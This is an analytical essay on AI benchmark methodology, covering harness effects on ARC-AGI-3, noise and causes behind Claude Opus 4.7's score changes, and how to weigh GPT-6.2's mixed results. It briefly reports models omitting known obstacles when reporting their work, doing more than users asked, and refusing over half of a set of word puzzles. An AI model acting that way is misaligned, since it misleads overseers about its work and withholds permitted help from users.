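OpenAI argues that the Standard harness understates its models' abilities because it discards the private reasoning they do before each action. OpenAI keeps that reasoning in the conversation during training, so the models learn to rely on it, and does the same in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. In the Standard harness, Sol had to work out the game again at every turn. With its reasoning preserved, it spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies.

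If that is right, part of the apparent harness gain comes from the match between the harness and the model's training. A model trained to keep good visible notes would lose less in the Standard harness. Suppose model A scores 80% in its own company's harness and 50% in a common one, while model B scores 65% and 60%. A is the better choice for a customer who can use its harness, but B leads the official ranking. Using the same software for both models doesn't remove this problem, because one of them may have been trained more with that kind of software.

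The official harness may not have tested every company's models under the same conditions in July. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had called OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked memory features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, Opus 5's 22-point lead over Sol was partly due to the difference in set-up. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, said there had been a lot of back and forth with OpenAI about how to test its models, particularly over compaction.

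A fuller crossed design would run every model in its own company's harness, in the common one and, where the software allows, in a competitor's. Gains in all of them would be strong evidence that a model is better. If it gained only in its own company's harness, it would still be a better product for that company's customers, but there would be less evidence of a general advance.

### Whether the harness belongs to the capability

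One reason to count the harness is that people who give Astra a long job in Codex also get preserved reasoning and compaction. TNW objects that an assembled system earned the 99.9% while OpenAI sells a model, but it also notes that any developer can turn on the same documented features. A test that disables them measures a product few people would choose. The full system matters even more when assessing risk, because an attacker will use whatever software works best.

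ARC Prize originally objected to counting scores from custom harnesses, and barred them from its leaderboard, because it wanted to measure the intelligence of the model rather than that of the people who had written software for one task. The Decoder reports an example from tests with Duke University, in which Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness evidently contained a strategy for one game, which would be useless for a different problem.

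Chollet rules out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided the tester reports the settings and the cost. The Provider Adapter is fair by this rule. It contains no strategy for any game, and Astra scored 99.9% with it on games that aren't public.

Strands Agents' harness is harder to classify. The company says that developers use the same software for ordinary work, and its tools for running commands and handling files are general. But the published code includes examples of valid game moves in its instructions, and it builds on PRO-LONG, a research harness that ARC Prize names as an early partner in testing the benchmark. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG and saw it write map readers, search programs and planners for each game. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance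 of the model and its tools, since the human players had no code interpreter.

People are partly arguing about two different claims. One is that OpenAI's system can now solve these games as efficiently as people. This is a claim about a product, and the 99.9% score supports it. The other is that Astra is a better model than Sol. That comparison requires the same harness for both models, and the evidence is Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%. ARC Prize now reports both conditions and says it will label each result. In November, however, its Results page listed GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in a single unlabelled column, so anyone reading down it would make the same mismatched comparison that TNW had to correct.

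### Score at equal cost

A harness can also raise a score just by spending more, for example by calling a model dozens of times, comparing the answers and keeping the best. A fair test therefore gives each set-up the same budget and compares their scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* helps by plotting score against cost and connecting the results for the same model at different effort levels.

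For Astra the comparison is easy. The most expensive run in the Provider Adapter cost $23,457 and the cheapest in the Standard harness cost $26,098, so the better harness was cheaper at every setting. On the games that both harnesses solved at the same effort, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. Extra spending can't explain the gain. (All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy, so a tester who kept strictly to that budget might have found a different gap.)

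An earlier case on ARC-AGI-2, a set of non-interactive puzzles, is less clear. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model, with 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. A system from the company Poetiq, built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54% at $30 a puzzle, but it used a different model and cost nearly 14 times as much. A fairer baseline would be Gemini 3 Pro alone with the same $30 a puzzle, spent, for example, on sampling many answers and choosing the most common one. Only a lead over that baseline would show that Poetiq's software was a good use of the money.

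Cost has drawbacks as a common unit. ARC Prize uses retail prices, which companies can change at any time. Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as Sol, so comparing them at equal cost partly measures OpenAI's pricing. Counting tokens avoids this problem, but it treats a token from a small model as equal to one from a model that is far more expensive to run.

### How long a harness gain lasts

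Johan Land later set a record of 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 with an orchestrated system, which used software to coordinate several calls to existing models without training a new one. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think beat that record days later with 84.6%. By July, a single model, Claude Opus 5, had scored 90.4% on the same benchmark, where ARC Prize tests models without an agent harness or tools.

Land's software might also have raised the newer models' scores, even though it lost its record, so a harness may be more than a short-lived way to get the next generation's score early. Running the newer models inside Land's software would test this. If the improvement shrank with each new model, that would suggest that developers were training the same skills into the models. This would now be hard to see on ARC-AGI-2, because a model that already scores above 90% can't gain much from any harness.

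The memory features were still valuable with Astra. They added 25 points to Sol's score on the public games and 37 to Astra's on the semi-private ones. Better training may reduce the need for good memory management more slowly than the need for orchestration. Orchestration tries to get better answers by using models more intensively, and a stronger model may need less of it. But a model that loses its earlier observations has to recover them somehow, however well it reasons.

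## Why the gains and losses of Claude Opus 4.7 are hard to trace to a cause

Outsiders could change GPT-6 Astra's harness while keeping the model fixed, but they can't separate the changes in Claude Opus 4.7 this way. Anthropic released it on 16 April 2026, about ten weeks after Opus 4.6, having simultaneously changed the model, the way it splits up text, and the controls over how long it reasons. Opus 4.7 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on most tests, but its score fell by more than 30 points on MRCR v2, which tests whether a model can find the right passage in a very long text.

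### Scores that rose and scores that fell

Most of the Opus 4.6 figures below come from Anthropic's system card for that model. The Opus 4.7 figures come from Anthropic's later card for Opus 4.8, which repeats many of them, and from accounts of the Opus 4.7 card by AllThings.How and Zvi Mowshowitz (*Part 1* and *Opus 4.7 Part 2* of his review).

| Test | Subject | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
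| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 80.8 | 87.6 | +6.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Software repair | 77.8 | 80.5 | +2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 91.3 | 94.2 | +2.9 |
| Structural biology | Science | 31 | 74 | +43 |
| FigQA, no tools | Scientific figures | 59.3 | 78.6 | +19.3 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Using a computer | 72.7 | 77.9 | +5.2 |
| GraphWalks BFS, 256K | Long text | 61.1 | 76.9 | +15.8 |
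| GraphWalks BFS, 1M | Long text | 16.3 | 40.3 | +24.0 |
| GraphWalks parents, 256K | Long text | 95.4 | 93.6 | −1.8 |
| GraphWalks parents, 1M | Long text | 48.6 | 56.6 | +8.0 |
| MRCR v2, 256K | Long text | 91.9 | 59.2 | −32.7 |
| MRCR v2, 1M | Long text | 78.3 | 32.2 | −46.1 |
| BrowseComp | Web research | 83.7 | 79.8 | −3.9 |
| CyberGym | Software flaws | 74 | 73 | −1 |

The two long-text tests, MRCR and GraphWalks, involve different tasks. In MRCR, a long conversation contains eight very similar items, such as poems on one subject, and the model has to return a particular one, for example the fourth. In GraphWalks, the text describes a network of points with random names. The model has to list either the points exactly a given number of links from a starting point ("BFS", for breadth-first search) or the points that link to it ("parents"). The labels 256K and 1M give the approximate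 length of the text in tokens.

Some of the smaller changes depend on when and how Anthropic ran the test. After Opus 4.7's release, the company fixed a bug in the zoom tool it used for OSWorld and raised the limit on output per turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, and the same model's score rose from 77.9 to 82.8. Opus 4.8 scored 83.4, which is 5.5 points above Opus 4.7's launch score and 0.6 above its corrected score.

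On DeepSearchQA, another web research test, Mowshowitz reported a small loss for Opus 4.7 at launch. The loss became a small gain when Anthropic reran the models without letting them summarise their earlier work. Opus 4.7 then scored 89.4 and Opus 4.6 scored 88.7, each with a margin of error of 1.8 points, so there is no clear difference between them.

The BrowseComp row also compares two set-ups. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 with thinking switched off, because the model did better that way, and had it summarise its history every 50,000 tokens. The Opus 4.7 figure comes from a later run with thinking on, summaries at 200,000 tokens and a new list of blocked websites. (Careless copying can also invent a loss. Opus 4.6 scored 60.7 on Finance Agent and Opus 4.7 scored 51.5, but the second figure is for version 2 of the test.)

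### How large a loss chance can produce

Suppose two models each have an 80% chance of answering a typical question, and a test has 500 questions. The standard error, which measures how far the difference between two independent runs typically strays from its true value, is

√(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 points. By the usual convention, a difference counts as significant if it is more than about two standard errors from zero, here 5 points. If nothing has really changed, a difference that large still turns up 5% of the time, half the time as a gain and half as a loss. Each test therefore has a 2.5% chance of showing a false loss.

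As with looking for one standout field among many, the chances add up over the rows of a release table. With 14 independent tests, the chance of at least one false loss is

1 − 0.975¹⁴ ≈ 30%

So a model that hadn't got worse at anything would still show a "significant" loss in almost a third of such tables. To keep the chance of any false loss at 2.5% across all 14 tests, the threshold would have to be about 2.9 standard errors, or 7.4 points on the 500-question test. The table above also has 14 rows, but they aren't independent, since four of them are versions of GraphWalks. Its chance of showing a false loss is therefore probably somewhat below 30%.

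The formula overstates the standard error when both models answer the same questions, because hard questions lower both scores. If the models' results differ on only 50 of the 500 questions, the standard error falls to about √50/500, or 1.4 points. This calculation is better when question-by-question results are available. Averaging several runs also reduces the error, but it can't make up for a small set of questions.

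Applied to the losses in the table, with the actual scores and the simpler formula, this gives:

| Test | Questions | Loss | Standard error | Loss in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphWalks parents, 256K | 100 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| CyberGym | 1,507 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| MRCR v2, 256K | 100 (assumed) | 32.7 | 5.6 | 5.8 |

The first two losses could easily be noise. The BrowseComp loss passes the usual threshold but not the stricter one, and the change of set-up is another reason to doubt it. Only the MRCR loss clearly needs an explanation, because it is far too big to be chance even if the test had only 100 questions at that length.

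### What the visible changes suggest

Anthropic's release post describes several changes that users can see. Mowshowitz adds two more, a later knowledge cutoff and the end of fixed thinking budgets.

| Change in Opus 4.7 | Likely place of the cause |
|---|---|
| A new tokenizer that turns the same text into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens | New or continued pre-training |
| A knowledge cutoff of January 2026 instead of May 2025 | New or continued pre-training |
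| Images of up to 3.75 megapixels, more than three times the old limit | The part of the system that takes in images |
| A new "extra high" effort level, and more thinking at high effort | Compute at the time of use |
| No fixed thinking budget, so the model decides how long to think | Compute at the time of use, and the training behind that decision |
| More literal instruction following | Post-training |
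| An experiment in reducing cyber ability | A deliberate choice in training |

When Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a tool for cropping images, which lets a model look closely at one part, its FigQA score rose from 58.0 to 78.3. Opus 4.7 scores 78.6 without the tool. This is what one would expect if blurry input had been Opus 4.6's main handicap, and Anthropic credits Opus 4.7's higher image resolution. Most of the gain between the two models without the tool may therefore have little to do with better reasoning about figures. Shrinking the images to the old limit before showing them to Opus 4.7 would test this.

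Effort is harder to interpret. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Opus 4.6 ended with $8,018 at high effort. Opus 4.7 ended with $7,971 at high effort and $10,937 with more, so the whole gain disappears at the setting with the same name. But longer thinking can't be the general explanation, because one tester, Håvard Ihle, found that Opus 4.7 without any thinking roughly matched Opus 4.6 at high effort on WeirdML, with a tenth of the tokens. (Settings with the same name also needn't mean the same amount of thinking in both models, which is why token counts are more useful than labels.)

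Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally, which suggests a change in post-training and can lower scores without any loss of ability. Anthropic warns that prompts written for older models may now give unexpected results, because those models interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts of them. One user quoted by Mowshowitz disliked Opus 4.7 at first, but after rewriting his standing instructions he found it much better than Opus 4.6 "on all fronts". A fair comparison would require prompts tuned separately for each model.

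Anthropic calls Opus 4.7 substantially better at following instructions, but one reader of Arena's ratings listed it as worse. Both could be right if Arena's voters prefer a model that guesses what they meant.

### Evidence for a new base model

A tokenizer cuts text into the pieces that a model processes. One tokenizer might cut "unbreakable" into "un" and "breakable", and another into "un", "break" and "able". During training, the model learns a list of numbers for each piece in its vocabulary. If the vocabulary changes, many of those lists no longer match any piece. The cleanest solution is to pre-train a new model from scratch, so a new tokenizer is a reason to suspect a new base model.

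A new tokenizer isn't proof of a new network, because a developer can change the tokenizer without training from scratch. The developer can keep the old network, set each new token's initial embedding to the average of the embeddings of the old tokens that spell the same text, and continue training until the network adapts. Or the developer can stop using some of the longer tokens and fall back on shorter ones already in the vocabulary, which would produce more tokens for the same text, as in Opus 4.7.

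The later knowledge cutoff does not establish that Opus 4.7 has a new base model. Anthropic gives the cutoff as January 2026, about eight months later than that of Opus 4.6, but continued training on an old base can also extend the cutoff. A developer who had to continue training anyway, to fit a new tokenizer, would naturally use newer text. The new tokenizer and the later cutoff could therefore have a single cause, so they should not count as independent evidence.

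The price stayed at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A much larger model would cost more to run, so the unchanged price is weak evidence against a big increase in size, since prices need not follow costs. Customers may still pay more, because a document that used to take 200,000 tokens and cost $1.00 to read can now take up to 270,000 and cost $1.35.

Speed could also be a clue to size, since a larger network usually takes longer to produce each token. But speed also depends on the chips, the queue and how many requests the company processes together. When Anthropic compared the delays of different agent set-ups for Opus 4.8, it calculated them from token counts at fixed reference speeds to exclude those influences. An outsider would learn more from how the delay grows as a prompt gets longer, because that depends partly on the type of attention.

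Opus 4.7 almost certainly had substantial training on new text. A new base model is plausible, but a heavily updated old one would fit the same facts.

### An ability reduced on purpose

Opus 4.7 is also a rare case of a developer saying it tried to make a model worse at something. According to the release post, Anthropic experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, that is, to lower them while leaving other skills intact. The post doesn't describe the method.

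| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 96% | 96% |
| CyberGym | 74% | 73% |
| Firefox, full exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Firefox, partial exploit | 22.8% | 45.2% |

These figures, from Mowshowitz's account of the system card, don't show whether the experiment worked. Two scores barely moved, though Cybench had little room to rise, and partial success on Firefox nearly doubled. Opus 4.7 looks 1 point worse than Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, but it would look about 6 points better against Anthropic's original figure of 67% for Opus 4.6.

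Programming and cyber skills don't reliably rise together, so flat cyber scores alongside better programming scores don't show that the attempt to reduce cyber skills succeeded. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the score on SWE-bench Verified went from 80.9 to 80.8, while the score on CyberGym went from 51.0 to 66.6. Testing whether the reduction worked would require a comparison with the same model trained without the experiment, which only Anthropic could provide.

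A low cyber score can also occur because the model lacks the ability, because it has the ability but refuses, or because a separate filter blocks the request before the model answers. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with such filters and a programme through which security professionals could apply to use the model for legitimate work. To tell these causes apart, a tester would have to switch off the filter, then use a version of the model without refusal training, and finally fine-tune it briefly on cyber tasks. If the ability came back after a few examples, earlier training had hidden it rather than removed it.

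A flat score is poor evidence that progress has slowed if the developer was trying to limit the model's abilities in the field being tested.

### Rival explanations for the long-text loss

Nobody outside Anthropic knows why the MRCR score fell. There are at least five candidate explanations, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Test that would decide |
|---|---|---|
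| Noise | The loss disappears in a repeat | Run both models several times on the same questions |
| No fixed thinking budget | Opus 4.6 also does badly when it sets its own thinking, and Opus 4.7 recovers when it thinks longer | Plot score against thinking tokens for both models |
| New tokenizer | The loss is about as large as a text up to 35% longer would cause | Compare the models at equal token counts |
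| New architecture or base model | The loss persists at every effort level and grows with length | Keep eight similar items and vary the length of the text around them |
| Training that favoured other skills | The loss is limited to certain kinds of task, and brief training on them removes it | Fine-tune on similar tasks, then test again |

Noise is out, given the size of the loss. Mowshowitz favours the thinking budget. His understanding is that Opus 4.6 got its high score with a very large budget, in a way that Opus 4.7 doesn't support. The system card for Opus 4.6 contradicts the simple version of this, because Anthropic ran MRCR both ways:

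| Opus 4.6 setting | 256K | 1M |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 64,000 thinking tokens | 91.9 | 78.3 |
| Model decides, at maximum effort | 93.0 | 76.0 |

Opus 4.6 did about as well when it decided how much to think as it did with a fixed thinking budget, so losing the fixed budget can't by itself explain Opus 4.7's drop to 59.2.

A weaker version of this explanation is still possible, in which Opus 4.7, when setting its own amount of thinking, thinks much less than Opus 4.6 did on the same question. Other tests give some evidence for this. The journalist Kelsey Piper asked models to name the author of an unpublished passage she had written. Opus 4.7 was right five times out of five with maximum thinking but was unreliable in the chat app, where it sometimes had to be prompted to think more. DuelLab's *Claude Opus 4.7 is the first Claude with a V-shaped effort curve* reports that the model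 did worse than Opus 4.6 at medium effort but better with no thinking and at the highest effort.

More thinking doesn't always improve a model's score. On MCP-Atlas, a test of using software tools, Opus 4.6 scored 59.5 at maximum effort, below Opus 4.5's 62.3. At high effort, one level down, it scored 62.7. The apparent loss from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 therefore depended on the effort setting, and a 3-point difference is small enough to doubt anyway.

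A rough calculation suggests that the tokenizer accounts for only about 3 of the 33 points Opus 4.7 lost on MRCR at 256K. Opus 4.6's score fell 13.6 points between 256K and 1M, as the text became about four times as long. That is two doublings, or 6.8 points per doubling. A text that is 35% longer has grown by log₂ 1.35 ≈ 0.43 of a doubling, which should lower the score by about 3 points. The longest texts may have had a further problem, because a conversation of 800,000 tokens could grow to 1.08 million and exceed the public limit of 1 million. But this can't explain the loss at 256K, where even the longest texts would grow to only about 350,000 tokens.

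The tokenizer might do harm in some way unrelated to length, for example by making it harder for the model to copy a passage exactly. GraphWalks partly tests this, because its answers are random names that the model must copy exactly. Opus 4.7 scored higher on three of the four versions of GraphWalks.

GraphWalks is also the best evidence against a general weakness caused by a new architecture or base. Opus 4.7's score on the longest BFS problems rose from 16 to 40, which should not have happened if it had simply become worse at using long texts. A narrower weakness is still possible, because the eight items in MRCR look almost equally relevant, and an attention mechanism that first makes a rough selection, like DeepSeek's, might confuse them more easily than random names. Anthropic hasn't published a comparison that would isolate such an effect, as DeepSeek did by matching the training of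 V3.2-Exp to that of its predecessor.

That leaves training. AllThings.How reports that Anthropic is phasing MRCR out, because the test stacks up distractors in ways that don't reflect real use. If the company had already stopped caring about this skill, it may have put its effort into others and let this one decline. The timing is convenient, of course. Two months earlier, Anthropic had presented the same test as evidence that Opus 4.6 led the field in long-context comprehension. But the criticism of the test could still be right, and a customer quoted on Anthropic's launch page reported the most consistent long-context performance of any model it had tried. (Companies choose the customers they quote, so this counts for little.)

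Opus 4.7 also lost ground on tasks without long text, which makes the training explanation more plausible. Lech Mazur, who runs his own benchmarks, found that it scored 72.8 on a test of recognising themes, compared with 80.6 for Opus 4.6. It refused more than half of his word puzzles based on the *New York Times* game Connections, and scored 90.9 on those it answered, against 94.7 for the older model. It is unclear how refusals should be counted, but they did not affect the themes test. Mowshowitz sees a pattern: the model does well on tasks that seem worth doing and badly on "silly puzzle benchmarks", a description that would also fit finding the fourth of eight similar poems.

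The pattern is suggestive at best, because it is easy to decide after the fact which tests were silly. It also doesn't separate two of the explanations. Training that made the model less inclined to work through tedious searches would probably make it think less about them, so the shorter thinking would be how the change in training took effect. Some combination of the two seems a more likely cause than the tokenizer, though a narrow effect of a new base model remains possible.

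### What Opus 4.8 adds

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May, six weeks after Opus 4.7. On GraphWalks it improved in every row:

| GraphWalks version | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFS, 256K | 61.1 | 76.9 | 85.9 |
| BFS, 1M | 16.3 | 40.3 | 68.1 |
| Parents, 256K | 95.4 | 93.6 | 99.3 |
| Parents, 1M | 48.6 | 56.6 | 83.3 |

It also scored 84.3 on BrowseComp, compared with 79.8 for Opus 4.7 in the updated set-up. The small losses on these two tests, if they were real, had therefore disappeared. But the long-context section of Anthropic's system card includes only GraphWalks results, so it doesn't show whether the one large loss, on MRCR, was also reversed.

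Opus 4.8 came out six weeks after Opus 4.7 and scored 28 points higher on the longest BFS problems. This suggests that Opus 4.7's base model was not what limited it on long texts. Six weeks is little time to pre-train and post-train a new model, so better post-training of the same base is the more natural explanation. But companies develop several models in parallel, and Opus 4.8 could have been started long before Opus 4.7 came out, so the gap between release dates is only a loose guide to how much work separates the two.

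MRCR is public, so outsiders can measure the missing score. At $5 per million input tokens, running 100 questions of 256,000 tokens costs about $130 on Opus 4.6 and up to $175 on Opus 4.7, before the cost of the answers. Running Opus 4.8 on the same questions and recording its thinking tokens would be especially informative. If it scored above 90 with the same tokenizer as Opus 4.7, the tokenizer would be very unlikely to be the cause. If its score recovered only with longer thinking, that would favour the thinking explanation. A score that stayed near 60 at every effort level would point to something in the training or the base model that Anthropic had not fixed, either because it tried and failed or because it did not try.

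## Whether the gains and losses of GPT-6.2 can be added up

Knowing why Claude Opus 4.7 did worse on one test does not settle whether it was the better model overall. The same problem arose on 17 November 2026, when OpenAI released two models with mixed results: GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship, and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work.

### What rose and what fell

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports gains on tests of professional and scientific work. The independent results in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) are more uneven. Artificial Analysis publishes a general Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and a separate Coding Agent Index.

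| Measure | Tester | Astra against GPT-6 Astra | Sol against GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | +5 | +2 |
| Coding Agent Index | Artificial Analysis | 0 | −3 |
| Agents' Last Exam, multistep professional work | OpenAI | +5.2 | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | OpenAI | +9 | – |
| GDPval v2, long projects | OpenAI | +6.2 | +5.3 |
| Price per input or output token | – | −20% | 0 |

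Astra's general gain looks like a refinement. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from about eight weeks earlier, so another 5 points in eleven weeks is no faster. (Two releases make a thin trend, and the index changed version in between.)

Sol's loss on coding comes mainly from a 14-point drop on SWE-Atlas-QnA, a test of answering questions about software. Artificial Analysis found that the new Sol leaves out key facts more often than its predecessor. OpenAI says the new models use fewer output tokens on demanding tasks. Shorter answers have room for fewer facts, so the lower token use and the lower score may have the same cause. Asking Sol for fuller answers would test this. Similarly, both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to a passage from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2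 System Card* (2026) quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

OpenAI's comparisons with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 need more care. OpenAI puts Astra 5.5 points ahead on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. The exclusion matters little for the lead, since Fable would have had to average about 75 points higher on those nine tasks than on the rest to match Astra. The cost comparison is less reliable, because Fable ran at its maximum effort and Astra one level lower.

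On Terminal-Bench-Science, OpenAI used a Fable score that Artificial Analysis had measured in a third-party harness. HK01's *OpenAI推GPT-6.2 Astra及Sol 效能升成本降 更首達自我改進門檻* notes that Anthropic reports 74.6% for the same model in Claude Code, so the two companies' figures are not directly comparable.

### How the weights decide

An overall verdict needs a weight for each test. If the changes are Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on, and the weights add up to 1, then

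overall change = *w*₁Δ₁ + *w*₂Δ₂ + … + *w*ₙΔₙ

Suppose a model gains 5 points on each of four tests and loses 14 on a fifth. With equal weights, the overall change is (4 × 5 − 14)/5 = +1.2 points. If the fifth test gets half the weight and the others share the rest, the same scores give an overall change of 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 14 = −4.5 points.

The gains and losses cancel when 5(1 − *w*) = 14*w*, which gives *w* = 5/19, or about 26%. This break-even weight is more informative than either average. Someone who spends a tenth of their time on the fifth kind of task is better off with the new model, but someone who spends half their time on it is better off with the old one.

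Weighting the changes also requires a point on one test to be comparable to a point on another, which Lewis disputes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. If models' scores range over 70 points on one test and 10 on another, a 14-point loss on the first is a fifth of the range, and a 5-point gain on the second is half. An analyst can divide each change by its test's range, but that is another choice of weights.

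The research firm SemiAnalysis was open about how it chose the fields for its benchmark, GDPx. The benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, and omits fields such as government and real estate, where the firm expects the best models to matter less. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked Astra first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, but called Astra bad at software engineering.

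The "alignment" field may account for most of that 2.9-point lead. Astra scored 37.6% in it and Fable 9.3%, according to a SemiAnalysis post quoted by Mowshowitz. If the 11 fields count equally, this gap contributes 28.3/11, or 2.6 points. Much of Astra's gain there came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which it asked permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Mowshowitz thinks the model is "pretty misaligned" and doubts that the metric measures alignment. But OpenAI also leads a second GDPx ranking that leaves out alignment, cybersecurity and biology and gives partial credit in law and finance.

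The ranking depends on how an index weights its tests. Artificial Analysis ranks Fable 5.2 ahead of Astra, while Mowshowitz reports that the two are level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model's score can also change when an index changes its tests. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 53 points on version 4.3 of its index in September and about 57 on version 5 by November.

### A quality with almost no weight

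Mowshowitz judges that Astra has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". It solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and it tends to do more than the user asked. Most benchmarks state the task precisely and grade the result automatically, so they give almost no weight to inferring what the user wants.

Many early users agreed with him. Every, a media and software company of about 30 people, tested Astra on its own work and reported that nobody who tried it switched back to it. Its staff found the writing worse than before and said the model stopped too soon when building complete programs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more to do to make the models "nice to work with".

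Others were enthusiastic, especially about mathematics. One user said Astra finished a project he had spent two months on with Claude Opus 5.5. Another called it an excellent code reviewer, though he had not asked it to build anything. Several used it under the direction of another company's model, which they relied on for judgement. Users disagreed about its writing, which one regular user found much clearer than that of the leading Claude models. Some of the disagreement may be due to timing, as one user who works on mathematics said the model refused his requests at first but became good after an update.

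SemiAnalysis thinks social media opinion measures how pleasant a model is, and that most people posting work on problems too easy to show the difference in ability. That may be right about mathematics, but a model that misreads a request wastes time on easy work too.

Users can avoid part of the weighting problem by keeping several models. In the invented example, someone who uses the new model for the four improved tasks and the old one for the fifth gains an average of 20/5 = 4 points, instead of 1.2. Similarly, one user quoted by Mowshowitz gives each problem to Sol first and turns to Astra only if Sol fails. This works only if the old model remains available and the user can tell which model suits each task.

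### The only ranking that needs no weights

One model dominates another if it scores at least as well on every test and better on at least one. Its weighted total is then at least as high under any set of weights. If it loses on even one test, a large enough weight on that test will put the other model ahead. Dominance also avoids the problem of unequal points, because it depends only on which model scores higher on each test.

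GPT-6.2 Astra dominates GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, the Coding Agent Index and price per token, because it scores higher on one index, matches GPT-6 Astra on the other and costs less. But Mowshowitz reads the system card as showing slight losses on some biology tests. If those tests are included, GPT-6.2 Astra no longer dominates, however small the losses are.

The comparison between Sol and the older flagship depends just as much on the measure used. GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra's 57 points on the Intelligence Index at about 15% of the cost per task. On coding, however, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) put the previous Sol 2 points below GPT-6 Astra. The new Sol scores 3 points lower than the previous one, so it should be about 5 below Astra.

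The more tests a release table includes, the less likely a new model is to dominate its predecessor by matching or beating it on every one. If the new model has an 80% chance of matching or beating its predecessor on each of 14 independent tests, the chance that it does so on all of them is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. Even at 90% per test, the chance is only 23%. Random variation in the scores can also make a model appear worse on a test when it isn't.

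Real benchmarks aren't independent, which makes gains and losses easier to add up. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones. A model several years newer therefore usually scores higher on nearly every benchmark, so the weight given to each one hardly matters. The weights matter most when comparing models as close as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol.

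### One large dimension and a small one

If scores mostly rise together, an analyst can remove the shared variation and examine what remains. Epoch AI did this in 2025 with principal component analysis. The method finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component captured about half of the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so it works as a measure of general capability. The second component had weights of both signs:

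| Test | Subject | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work as an agent | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building in a game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Understanding images | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research mathematics | −0.26 |

A model that gains one unit on The Agent Company and loses one on FrontierMath moves 0.42 + 0.26 = 0.68 units along this component. The analyst described the pattern as good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and mathematics, and a colleague recognised it as "Claude". The five models with the highest values were all from Anthropic, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. GPT-4o-mini and the far more capable GPT-5 were both among the lowest, so the component measures something other than overall capability.

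The finding is fragile. When Epoch AI compared the components with those in random data of the same shape, the second component was only borderline significant. Many scores were also missing, and the analyst estimated them from the five most similar models. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, this could make Claude models look more alike than they are.

### Whether a shift points to targeted training

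Epoch AI thinks Anthropic made Claude this way on purpose, by concentrating on agentic coding. The essay contrasts two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, improving one underlying ability raises every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers invest in improving each one. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Claude is skilled at agentic tasks but not exceptional at mathematics.

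A shift along such a component is a reason to suspect targeted post-training, but several other changes could cause one:

- A weaker image encoder would lower VideoMME and VPCT and push a model towards the Claude end.
- More code in the pre-training data could raise the agentic scores before post-training starts.
- Longer reasoning could raise FrontierMath, although GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, is also at the OpenAI end.
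- A better harness would help on the agentic tests and do nothing for the others.

GPT-6.2 doesn't fit the 2025 pattern well. Astra improved on agentic professional work but stayed level on agentic coding, though one might expect the two skills to move together along Epoch AI's second component.

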